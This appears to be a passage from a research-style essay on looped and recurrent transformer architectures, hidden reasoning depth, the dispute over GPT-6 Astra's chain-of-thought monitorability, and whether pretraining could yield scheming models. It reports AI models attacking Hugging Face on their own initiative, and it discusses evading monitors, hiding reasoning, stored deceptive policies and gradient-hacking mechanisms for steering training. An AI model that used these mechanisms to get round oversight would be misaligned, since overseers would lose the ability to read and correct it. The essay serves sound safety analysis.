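Looping doesn't save memory in the cache, which stores the data that attention reads from earlier tokens. The vectors in the second round differ from those in the first, so each round needs its own cache entries. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers tried sharing entries between the rounds, which halved the cache, but the model performed worse.

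The number of loops varies widely. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Jonas Geiping and colleagues described in 2025, has two layers at the start, two at the end and a block of four in between. The block ran 32 times on average in training, which makes the network 132 layers deep, and up to 64 times in tests. Later models have used far fewer loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), a post by a co-author of the June 2026 study of no-CoT time horizons, reports that a model called Ouro uses four loops and the larger Loopie only two. That part of the post is an AI-written literature summary, but it agrees with Nanbeige's experience that a few loops are currently the best trade-off.

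### Carrying hidden information through the text

In a transformer, looped or not, the depth available for each token is normally fixed. But in a classic recurrent network, each layer also receives its own output from the previous token, so information can move to the next token without going up a layer. The longest path through L layers and T tokens has about L + T moves. With vectors of D numbers, each move takes about log D operations, so the opaque serial depth is O((L + T) log D).

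For an ordinary transformer, the text length T appears only inside a logarithm. With 60 layers and a text of 100,000 tokens, the longest path goes through 60 layers in a transformer but has about 100,060 moves in a recurrent network. People can still read the tokens a recurrent network writes, but its reasoning no longer has to pass through them.

Some networks carry a hidden state but avoid most of this depth. Mamba updates its state by a linear rule, so two consecutive updates can be combined into one. Merging updates in pairs, like the shuffles in the cup problem, makes the depth grow with the logarithm of the text's length. For this reason, Redwood Research counts Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. The same applies to models such as Kimi-K3, which use a related kind of layer called a DeltaNet.

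Continuous latent thoughts add depth in another way. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, and repeats this for a number of steps before it answers. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a hidden state consists of thousands of numbers and can pass much more information to the next step. Each step also adds the depth of a whole forward pass. A 60-layer model that takes 1,000 such steps does 60,000 layers of computation in a row without producing anything a person can read.

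A model may not learn to use all that depth. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies CODI, a method that trains a model to replace written reasoning with a fixed number of latent thoughts. The network had three layers and six latent thoughts. Its task was to start with the first number in a list and, for each later number, multiply the running result by that number, add 1, and take the remainder after division by 50. For the list 7, 9, 4, the results are 7, then 14 (the remainder of 64), then 7 (the remainder of 57).

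With two or three steps, Liang and Pan could read every intermediate result from the latent thoughts. With four or more, they could read only the last one or two. The network had learned a shortcut, which works because some multiplications erase earlier information. Multiplying by 10, for instance, leaves only five possible remainders, whatever came before. When they divided by a prime number instead, so that early numbers usually still mattered, accuracy dropped and the intermediate results disappeared. This was a tiny network on an artificial task, and larger ones may do better. But the result suggests that the depth of such a design may not be a good measure of how much reasoning it does.

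The third way to carry hidden information from token to token depends on how a looped transformer manages its cache. If the cache keeps separate entries for each round, round 1 at a new token reads only what round 1 produced at earlier tokens, and the depth stays at k × r. But if the network runs ten rounds per token and the cache has space for only five, round 6 overwrites the entry from round 1, round 7 overwrites the entry from round 2, and so on.

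When the network starts on the next token, round 1 reads an entry that round 6 wrote, so the result of six rounds returns to the start without becoming text. That result can pass through the rounds at this token, enter the cache again and continue at the following token. Each token adds about five rounds to the path, so after 1,000 tokens the path is about 5,000 rounds long, even though no token received more than ten. The visible tokens could be filler. Huginn's developers describe such a scheme and note that it makes the computation deeper than the number of rounds. Limiting opaque serial depth therefore requires knowing how the cache works as well as limiting the rounds per token.

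### Two-hop questions with the same depth

Huginn's scores on reasoning benchmarks rose as it ran more loops, in some cases dramatically. But more loops also mean more computation, so those scores can't show whether reusing the same layers has any advantage. Researchers can test this with two-hop questions by comparing a looped network with an ordinary one of equal depth.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with invented facts about 2,000 entities. As in the experiment by Wang, Yue and colleagues, 5 per cent of the 40,000 facts were isolated, meaning they never appeared in a two-hop training example. The looped networks had four layers and ran them two, four or eight times.

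| Network | Depth | New questions that combine two isolated facts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, run once | 4 | Never learned |
| 8 layers, run once | 8 | Never learned |
| 4 layers, run twice | 8 | Learned after about 7,000 passes through the data |
| 4 layers, run four times | 16 | Learned after about 2,000 passes through the data |

The two networks with a depth of 8 do the same amount of computation, and the one that failed has more weights. Its upper layers never stored the isolated facts, as in the earlier experiment. The looped network sends the bridge entity back through the layers that stored those facts.

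Kohli and colleagues also trained looped networks on chains of facts up to a certain length and then tested them on longer chains. The networks could follow some of the longer chains if they ran more loops than in training. But too many loops made the answers worse, an effect the group calls overthinking, and this kept the networks from following very long chains.

Looping does not always work this well. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test with two separate groups of 500 invented entities. A network that ran its layers twice was trained on all 10,000 facts about both groups, but its 10,000 two-hop training questions covered only the first group. It scored 71.1 per cent on new questions about the first group and 8.3 per cent on questions about the second.

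Even for the second group, the network gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 100 per cent at the end of the first round. But the vector from that round was a poor match for the one the network uses when it reads the entity's name as a token, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The layers had learned to look up facts from clean token vectors and now received a much noisier one.

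Fu and colleagues then mixed the vector passed between rounds with the clean vector of the most likely token, without further training. When the clean vector made up a tenth of the mix, the score on the second group rose to 25.9 per cent. When it made up about half, the scores on both groups came close to 100 per cent. Shi's change to fine-tuning had helped Llama 3 8B in a similar way. DiscoLoop, a design by Fu's team, builds the mixing into the network and reached near-perfect accuracy with much less training. It also achieved a lower loss than other looped transformers in pretraining on ordinary text.

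These networks are small, and their facts are strings of symbols. Still, the comparison at equal depth matters for judging latent reasoning from depth alone, because the two networks that are eight layers deep have practically the same opaque serial depth, yet only one can combine isolated facts.

Perplexity may not show the difference either. Kohli and colleagues cite an earlier study that pretrained language models on 250 billion tokens and compared looped networks with ordinary ones of the same depth. The looped networks were more inclined towards reasoning, but they had worse perplexity and memorised less, as expected of networks with fewer weights. A looped model could therefore be better at latent reasoning than its perplexity suggests, and draganover found this pattern for Astra.

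### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026), The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth and that the technique hides some or all of the model's reasoning. The article, published at the start of September, shortly before the model's release, also said that OpenAI had limited the use of loops to keep the written reasoning legible.

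*Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) collected reactions to the reports. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move potentially reckless. He pointed to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Investigators could reconstruct the attack largely because they could read the models' chains of thought.

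Many of the critics were less worried about Astra itself than about its successors. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, said he didn't know whether Astra's reasoning was much harder to monitor. According to *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI's Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), he worried that OpenAI could massively increase the recurrence if it pursued the technique. Others feared that competitors would copy the design and take it further.

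Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is at most about twice as deep as in GPT-4. He said that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring the chain of thought and has worked to preserve it since its first reasoning models. He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons unrelated to architecture. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asks developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models.

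If the limit holds, it counters the most alarming reading of the news. Running 32 layers twice is not inherently harder to monitor than running 64 layers once, and twice GPT-4's depth is still tiny compared with what latent thoughts or a recurrent network would allow. But Pachocki did not say how Astra's cache works. His figure does not rule out depth that grows with the text unless it covers a whole response rather than a single token.

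Ryan Greenblatt welcomed the information about depth but raised a further problem, which *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes at length. OpenAI might have set the number of loops low for now and could raise it with little or no extra training. The developer of an ordinary transformer would have to add layers and train them to increase its depth. Greenblatt asked whether Astra would perform better with more loops, whether its latent reasoning was above the previous trend, and whether the design makes it natural to scale up depth in future models. He added that he would be much less concerned if more loops brought little benefit.

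The evidence from other models is mixed. Huginn was able to use more loops than it typically had in training, while Nanbeige gained little from a third loop. No published test shows what happens in a frontier-size model.

Doubling the number of layers may also matter more than it seems. The post estimates from tests of open models that 1.3 times as many layers goes with twice the no-CoT time horizon. At that rate, doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times as long. But deeper models usually have more weights and better training too, so depth probably explains only part of the increase, and the post expresses little confidence in the exact number. The post also estimates, more reassuringly, that a model might need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors in SHADE-Arena, a test in which AI agents attempt hidden side tasks.

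The machine-learning educator Sebastian Raschka thinks the debate has overstated the importance of loops. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), he examines whether loops are related to hidden chains of thought. In a shorter note, he points out that reusing layers does not stop a model from writing out its reasoning. It adds computation before the next token, just as extra layers would. He accepts that a model with more loops may need fewer written steps, but says a larger ordinary model would have the same advantage.

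Raschka's preferred explanation for Astra's shorter reasoning is that better models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna writes 80 per cent more tokens than the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar results, and nobody takes this as evidence that some of Sol's reasoning is hidden. Raschka acknowledges that OpenAI's safety documentation reports a decline in how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning, but he sees no evidence that loops caused it.

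That explains why Astra writes less when it is free to write, but is less convincing as an explanation of what Astra can do when it may not write at all. Subramani found that Astra can answer questions with about four or five hops, while Sol manages two or three. He objects that greater intelligence doesn't explain how the network carries out the additional lookups. He suggests that loops let the model retrieve facts from its lower layers repeatedly, and that they pass back far more information than a token could.

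The experiment by Kohli and colleagues demonstrates this mechanism in small networks, without any increase in depth. The mechanism could reconcile Pachocki's figure with Astra's unusual results. Better training could also have contributed to those results, and outsiders can't separate the two effects. OpenAI could settle this only by comparing models trained the same way with and without loops.

### Disclosing depth without disclosing the design

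Outsiders had no agreed way to check a claim like Pachocki's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, had already acknowledged the underlying problem in January 2026. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advised developers to prefer, all else equal, architectures that need written text for serial reasoning. But the brief gives no threshold, so a developer could reasonably argue that a model with two loops still follows the advice.

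A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) called on companies to regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. A design is easier to abandon at the prototype stage than after a company has built products on it.

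A company could state its model's depth as a multiple of a well-known open model's depth, without revealing its architecture. An outside evaluator could check the claim by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false statements.

Such a comparison works only if everyone agrees on what counts as readable. Redwood Research counts a model's output tokens as readable if the model first learned to use them by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code. The developer must not add new tokens without human meaning or train the model to use its tokens as a code for hidden states. Training also must not adjust the tokens directly, as if they were another layer of the network. COCONUT's latent thoughts fail this test, while ordinary chains of thought pass even if later training makes them hard to follow. Redwood Research accepts this weakness because the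 definition lets a company calculate a design's depth before paying to train it.

For an ordinary transformer, the depth is roughly:

depth = L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

Both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of about a million tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 20 + 17) = 5,100. If it runs all its layers twice, the depth is 10,200. If it instead uses 1,000 latent thoughts, the depth is 5.1 million. These figures aren't comparable with those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues for Gemma 3, because Redwood Research lets a single gate compute any function of two numbers. By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000.

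The measure clearly separates models with latent thoughts from today's models, but it separates looped models less clearly. A 60-layer network that runs twice is as deep as an ordinary network with 120 layers. Redwood Research still considers a doubling significant, since it equals years of growth in the depth of ordinary models. The measure also has known errors. It gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of some long but trivial calculations, and it can miss AI agents that exchange hidden states, because the exchange may add little depth.

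Measuring depth alone would also have missed the advantage of looping in the experiment by Kohli and colleagues. The proposal partly makes up for this with other kinds of evidence. Companies could report whether a new design improves the answers a model gives without written reasoning by more than the model's general ability would predict. They would also test whether a model can learn to carry out a forbidden side task without revealing it in its chain of thought, and let outside experts see the full results. They would publish a policy on how they weigh performance against the ability to monitor a model.

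*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) focuses on the written reasoning itself and asks companies to disclose four indicators, such as how natural and faithful the reasoning is. Its audit found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each disclosed some of the four, but not all. These indicators would show when a chain of thought has become unreliable, though possibly only after a company has trained the model.

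### Depth during pretraining

A design that deepens reasoning when a model generates text may not do so in pretraining, where the network processes a finished document. The table compares 60-layer networks on a 1,000-token text by the approximate number of layers, or moves between tokens, on the longest hidden path.

| Design | Generating text | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 60 | 60 |
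| Looped twice, separate cache entries | 120 | 120 |
| Looped ten times, space for five rounds in the cache | 300,000 | 600 |
| Classic recurrent network | 1,060 | 1,060 |
| 1,000 latent thoughts, added after pretraining | 60,000 | 60 |

If a developer loops a network's layers from the start of pretraining, every prediction in pretraining passes through more layers of computation. Nanbeige's developers looped its layers for all 28 trillion tokens of its training data. Each prediction could therefore use 44 layers of computation, and the looped layers could reuse the facts they stored.

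A shared cache adds nothing further when training handles all tokens in parallel. Every token goes through round 1 at the same time, so round 1 at one token can't use the result of round 6 at the previous token. The very long path exists only when the model generates text one token at a time or a developer trains it that way.

Models also usually learn to use latent thoughts after pretraining. In CODI, for example, a model learns them from a version of itself that writes out its steps. A developer could insert latent thoughts between the tokens of pretraining documents, but each would add a forward pass, making training on trillions of tokens far more expensive.

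A classic recurrent network would loosen these limits most. Teacher forcing replaces the network's predicted tokens with the real ones but leaves its hidden state alone, so even in pretraining the network could carry intermediate results from the beginning of a document to the end and work on them at every token. But it would have to process those tokens one after another, which makes training slow and is a large part of why developers turned to transformers.

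## Judging whether a model in pretraining could plan

According to the argument from the missing notes, a model in pretraining never reads text it has written. Few developers publish enough about their training runs for outsiders to check this. One exception is the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which released the training data, logs and 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) with *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six language models.

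### When a model reads its own words

The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters. It learned purely by next-token prediction, first on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and then on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text in a stage called mid-training. Its developers only then used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own text and training favours whatever scores well.

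The model did generate text before then, when its developers tested it. They usually kept a checkpoint for evaluation every 5,000 training steps, or about every 168 billion tokens. Some tests, such as programming tasks, require a model to generate an answer while reading what it has already written. At the end of mid-training, before any reinforcement learning, the model scored 92.5 per cent on AIME 2026, a difficult mathematics competition, presumably by writing out long solutions.

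A model can therefore reason at length in writing well before training ends, if prompted. But evaluators run a copy, and what the copy writes doesn't enter the training data. K2-Horizon's developers did use test results to choose later data, so the model's answers had some influence on its training, but only through people's decisions.

Pretraining data also includes a great deal of text generated by other models. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic, and nearly 17 per cent of the corpus consists of worked problems with explicit reasoning. Mid-training often adds records of AI agents. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) report that frontier models now include a mid-training stage, whereas earlier pretraining text contains almost no agent records. In their own recipe at NVIDIA, agent records make up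 10 per cent of the mixture and cover more than a million tasks and attempts, some by earlier models that served as teachers.

The new model still predicts these records under teacher forcing, like any other document. They may include notes from a close predecessor, though not the new model's own. If the predecessor wrote down a plan and nobody filtered it out, the new model could learn from it.

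Some researchers have gone further and put reinforcement learning into pretraining itself. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model has to write a chain of thought before it predicts the next token of an ordinary document. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward each such thought by how much it improves the prediction:

reward = log p(next token, given the text and the thought) − log p(next token, given the text alone)

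The second probability comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't see the thought. Suppose a thought raises the probability of "owner" after "The dog chased its" from 5 to 20 per cent. The reward is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4, and training makes similar thoughts more likely. In a run like this, the model reads its own reasoning and training shapes that reasoning, so the premise is false.

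The method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0 per cent, which gives developers a reason to adopt it. So far, though, Hatamizadeh and colleagues have applied it only to models of up to 12 billion parameters that had already been through ordinary pretraining, and only to one randomly chosen token per document.

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) had a 1.4-billion-parameter model write several versions of the next 128 tokens of a document. A stronger model compared these attempts with the original text and an improved version of that text, and training favoured the winner. They also tried this from the start of pretraining, when the model's attempts are too poor to win often. Li, Li and colleagues at Tencent (2025) worked on the same idea in *Reinforcement Learning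 on Pre-Training Data*.

There seems to be no technical need to wait until pretraining is over to apply reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied it to checkpoints of a small model that trained on 50 billion tokens in total. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, reinforcement learning raised the model's score on grade-school mathematics from about 2 to 18 per cent, although some runs at that stage failed to improve. They describe reinforcement learning after pretraining as standard practice, but note growing interest in using it earlier.

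Sampling from checkpoints is therefore routine, while reinforcement learning during pretraining appears in these publications only in experiments on fairly small models. The premise is probably true of most large runs in 2025 and 2026, in the sense that the model's own text doesn't affect its weights. But the leading companies publish too little for outsiders to be sure about any particular run.

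### Choosing only the next output

The next step in the argument is that all the model's reasoning must fit into one forward pass, which has too few serial steps for a harmful plan. A common reply is that each pass only has to choose the next output and doesn't have to contain the whole plan, just as someone driving to work doesn't replan the whole route at every junction.

Choosing how to act is unusually easy for a scheming model during pretraining. If it intends to keep its goals until it is deployed, it does best to predict the next token as well as it can, which is also what a model without that intention does. To work this out from scratch in every forward pass, the scheming model would have to recognise that it is in training, recall that training changes a model that predicts badly, infer that the change could affect its goals, and decide to predict well.

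That makes about four dependent steps, which is more than the best models of 2025 could reliably do from memory. A model would need fewer steps if it had memorised some of the connections or if the document it was processing contained them.

The weights might also contain a ready-made policy, such as behaving well until deployment. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest without working out why this helps it, because the behavior evolved over many generations. Similarly, hundreds of thousands of training updates could build a strategy into the weights that a single forward pass is too shallow to derive.

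Human writing is an obvious source for such a policy. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* (2023) points out that base models learn to deceive by predicting millions of examples of people doing it. Later training could reuse this skill. For instance, if human raters slightly prefer flattering answers, reinforcement learning might produce a policy of pretending to be honest, because the network already contains most of what that policy needs.

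A base model that continues a swindler's letter is imitating the swindler and needn't have any aim of its own. To scheme, the model would have to know how people deceive and also apply that knowledge to its own situation, in pursuit of its own goal.

The two premises about depth are therefore convincing only for long plans that a model has to work out from scratch. They don't apply to a stored policy, so the dispute depends on whether pretraining would ever store one.

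### Whether pretraining would reward a scheming policy

Sceptics argue that training on next-token prediction does not favour schemers. Under teacher forcing, a model's prediction has no effect on the text that follows, so making a worse prediction now cannot lead to a better result later.

A schemer would also need a goal that reaches extremely far ahead, since it might have to wait through trillions of tokens before it could act. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, takes small steps, each of which reduces the loss on the current batch of text. A goal that reached only slightly further ahead wouldn't make scheming worthwhile, so small steps would be unlikely to produce the long-range goal a schemer needs.

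The sceptics add that a long-term goal and an awareness of being in training are useful for scheming only in combination. Suppose their strengths are a and b, and the benefit of scheming is proportional to a × b. The gradient measures the effect of changing each strength while the other stays fixed. If b is zero, increasing a has no benefit, and vice versa, so when both are zero, training does not favour developing either.

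But a model can learn about training for other reasons. Knowing how companies train language models helps it predict an article on the subject, so b may already be well above zero. Mid-training weakens the sceptics' case further. Singhal and colleagues use agent records that include the instructions and tool definitions the agent received, which describe an AI model's situation in some detail. Training on these records also rewards a network for predicting what an agent will do next in pursuit of a goal, often over many steps.

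Experiments by Wu, Morris and Levine showed that ordinary training rewards a network for computing things early that help with later predictions, so the claim that training optimizes only for the current token is also too strong. But that preparation extends only to the end of the document and serves only prediction.

Some sceptics add that training rewards multiplication more directly than plotting, so a network that can't multiply in one forward pass presumably hasn't learned to plot in one either. GPT-5.5's multiplication scores have made that argument out of date.

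The sceptics' best argument still holds. In pretraining, a schemer's predictions can at most be as good as those of a model that simply predicts, so scheming has no benefit for a and b to multiply. It is probably also a disadvantage. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* argues that pretending to be something takes more machinery than being it. Whenever the pretence fails, training weakens the parts of the network that caused the failure. Training also gradually overwrites machinery that never improves a prediction, using its weights for something else.

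Training could still preserve some of the machinery for scheming because it has other uses. For example, a network that can model a scheming character is better at predicting novels and court records. But prediction doesn't obviously reward the network for treating itself as that character. A stored scheming policy therefore seems unlikely to come from next-token prediction alone, and much more likely once reinforcement learning rewards a model for the results of its actions.

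### The same decision in every pass

Passes that use the same weights can arrive at the same plan without exchanging information, just as two unconnected copies of a chess program choose the same move in the same position. They can therefore agree even if the last premise is true and no plan survives from one pass to the next without notes.

Each training step for the largest K2-Horizon model covered about 33.5 million tokens, so about that many predictions came from exactly the same weights. The software then changed the weights slightly and repeated the process, 450,000 times over pretraining. A decision that depended on a delicate chain of reasoning could easily be lost over these updates, while one that relied on a robust, often-used part of the network might survive.

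Suppose that in each pass, the model has to follow three dependent steps to arrive at its plan, and that it succeeds 34 per cent of the time, like Gemini 3 Pro on three-hop questions. If the passes are independent, the chance that ten in a row all succeed is:

0.34¹⁰ ≈ 0.00002

This calculation assumes that every pass derives the plan afresh. On that assumption, the chance that all ten passes succeed is about 2 in 100,000, which seems to rule out any plan that needs steady cooperation. With a stored policy, each pass only has to recognise the situation. If it does so 99 per cent of the time, all ten succeed in about 90 per cent of cases.

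The passes are also unlikely to be independent. A score of 34 per cent is an average over many questions, and a model may get some right nearly every time and others almost never. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 got 86 per cent of Greenblatt's two-fact sums right, but it answered the one about uranium and Euler correctly in all 128 attempts. If each attempt had independently had an 86 per cent chance of success, the probability of 128 successes would be about four in a billion.

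The table shows how much the assumptions matter. The average success rate per pass is about 34 per cent in every row except the second.

| Assumption | Chance that all ten passes succeed |
|---|---|
| The plan is derived afresh, and passes are independent | 0.002% |
| The policy is stored and each pass recognises the situation 99% of the time | 90% |
| One plan in five works 95% of the time, the others 19% | 12% |
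| One plan in three works every time, the others never | About 34% |

The 128 attempts all used the same question, but pretraining documents vary far more. A model that detects that it is in training while processing an essay about AI may not detect this while processing a recipe. Agreement across documents is therefore probably weaker than agreement across repeated attempts. If each pass independently has a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of a thousand successes in a row is about 4 in 100,000.

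Some plans, however, can succeed even if some forward passes don't carry them out. If the plan is to predict well and wait, a pass that fails to detect the situation will still predict well. A plan to influence training would have to be carried out in many passes, but not all of them, because each update averages over the whole batch.

Without notes, a plan can last only if the model's weights contain a disposition that repeatedly produces the same decision and that survives training.

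### Acting through the weights

Waiting for deployment requires no action. Gradient hacking, in which a model changes its predictions to steer its own training, would be very hard to direct toward a particular result.

For each token in the vocabulary, the training signal at the output is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if it is the real next token. In "The dog chased its owner", the model gave "owner" 5 per cent and "tail" 40 per cent, so the signals are −0.95 and +0.40, which push the probability of "owner" up and that of "tail" down. If the model deliberately gave "owner" only 1 per cent, its signal would be −0.99, a slightly stronger push in the same direction. The target is the real next token in the document, whatever the model predicts. The model can affect only how strong the push is and which parts of the network are active, and therefore change most.

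Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed in *Gradient hacking* (2019) that a deceptive model might steer its own training. In his scenario, developers can detect deceptive reasoning but can check for it only once, at the end of training. A model with this information could try to become one that behaves just as badly but no longer reasons about deception, so the check would find nothing.

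In his example of how a model might control an update, the model has a built-in check that makes it perform terribly if its goal has changed. Any small change to the goal would then increase the loss, so gradient descent would leave the goal alone without the check ever having to go off.

A simple formula shows both the appeal of this idea and its weakness:

loss = −g + c × g²

In this formula, g is how far training has moved the goal from where it started, and c is the strength of the check. The term −g is based on the assumption that moving the goal improves predictions, and c × g² is the check's penalty. With c at 50, the loss is lowest when g is 1/(2c), or 0.01, so the goal hardly moves. But c also depends on weights that training can change, and unless g is exactly zero, lowering c reduces the loss.

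The pressure on c is g², only 0.0001 here, so the check weakens very slowly at first. In this toy model, a check ten times as strong lasts about a thousand times as long, but every check eventually fails. A real network has billions of other weights, many of which could weaken or bypass the check, so it would probably fail much sooner.

Sceptics make the same point in general terms. Gradient descent adjusts every connected part of the network at once, including any part that would interfere with training. A model also can't deter an update by making the loss rise afterwards, because gradient descent responds only to the local slope of the loss. If a check goes off only after a large change, gradient descent doesn't detect it in advance. It triggers the check, the loss rises, and later updates remove the check. Hubinger himself no longer endorses this example.

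Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, takes an intermediate position in *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (2022). He doubts that a model can create a point where training gets stuck, because such points are rare when there are so many weights. But he thinks a model might still influence its training for a while. At some moments in training, a small push in one direction could have large effects later. The knowledge and reasoning behind the decision to interfere might also be so widely useful that training changes them only slowly, while the part the model targets changes much more. Even a temporary effect could matter if it lasted until deployment.

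The practical evidence favours the sceptics, but it is limited. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (2021) summarises a long discussion among people who tried to build an example by hand. They found no good one, but they couldn't prove none exists. Developers with full control over the data and training procedure have also trained models to resist later fine-tuning, but a few hundred further training steps consistently removed the protection. A model that could influence only its own activations and predictions would have a much harder task than those developers did.

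Real training departs from the ideal procedure in ways that a model might exploit. For example, developers clip unusually large updates, so part of the network may receive a smaller correction than it otherwise would. In the largest K2-Horizon run, clipping affected about 1.5 per cent of steps in the first phase of pretraining and 0.5 per cent in the second, so a model would have had few opportunities to exploit it.

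A crude attempt at interference might also trigger a rollback. The K2-Horizon developers used a program that monitored the training loss and returned to an earlier checkpoint if the loss stayed too high for ten steps, which would erase any influence on the weights since that checkpoint. But unusual losses alone would not reveal an attempt, because the run had 154 ordinary spikes that the developers left in its history.

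Reinforcement learning gives a model far more control, because the model generates the text that training rewards or penalises. Ngo notes that a model could avoid an action it predicts would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. In the method of Tan and colleagues, the model's own continuation can replace the document's text as the target. Synthetic data also gives a model influence, though more slowly, because a model that writes training data for its successor produces some of the tokens the successor will learn to predict. So the strongest objection to gradient hacking is that the document sets the target, but this objection holds only while people or unrelated models write the documents.

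### What to establish about a training run

The argument can hold for one pretraining run and fail for another, so judging a particular run requires facts about it. Each answer in the right-hand column would weaken the argument.

| What to find out | Answer that weakens the argument |
|---|---|
| Does any text the model generates affect its weights? | Yes, through reinforcement learning or training on its own continuations |
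| What can a checkpoint do while people test it? | It can use tools or reach outside systems, or nobody reads its output |
| How deep is the computation behind each prediction? | The network loops its layers many times or carries a hidden state through the document |
| How many dependent steps can a base checkpoint do silently? | Three or more, especially about its own training |
| Does it recognise training consistently? | Yes, even in documents that have nothing to do with AI |
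| What does the data contain about AI systems? | Many agent records, text by a close predecessor, or detailed accounts of scheming |
| Could the model predict or influence its updates? | It knows the order of the data, or it helped to write the data |
| When do researchers examine its activations? | Only after training |

The question about self-generated text should come first. If the answer is yes, the model can use that text as notes, spread its reasoning over many passes, and exert some control over what training rewards. This leaves little support for the rest of the argument. If the answer is no, the tests of silent reasoning matter more.

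Those tests should use base checkpoints. Base models often don't follow instructions, so Bansal and colleagues put eight worked examples before each question. Scores can also drop temporarily. At one checkpoint during mid-training, the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model scored about 28 percentage points lower on a general-knowledge test than before, with no matching jump in its loss, and it had recovered by the next checkpoint. An assessor should therefore test several neighbouring checkpoints before concluding that a model lacks an ability.

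The questions should cover what a scheming model would need to know, such as what happens to a model that fails a safety test, alongside trivia of the same difficulty. Each question should appear in many contexts, to show whether the model reaches the same answer every time or only on average. Outsiders could do all of this for K2-Horizon and also search its training data for facts that appear together, while for most frontier models only the developer can.

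None of these tests would reveal a stored policy, since a model can follow one without being good at silent reasoning. To find one, researchers would have to look inside the network. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* suggests giving a base model texts that are likely to continue either honestly or deceitfully, and finding the activations that occur only with deceit. Researchers would then check for those activations in frequent snapshots of the model during later training. If they became common in situations that gave no reason for deceit, the developers should restart that stage with a different setup. Training the model not to show those activations could instead teach it to deceive in ways that are harder to detect.
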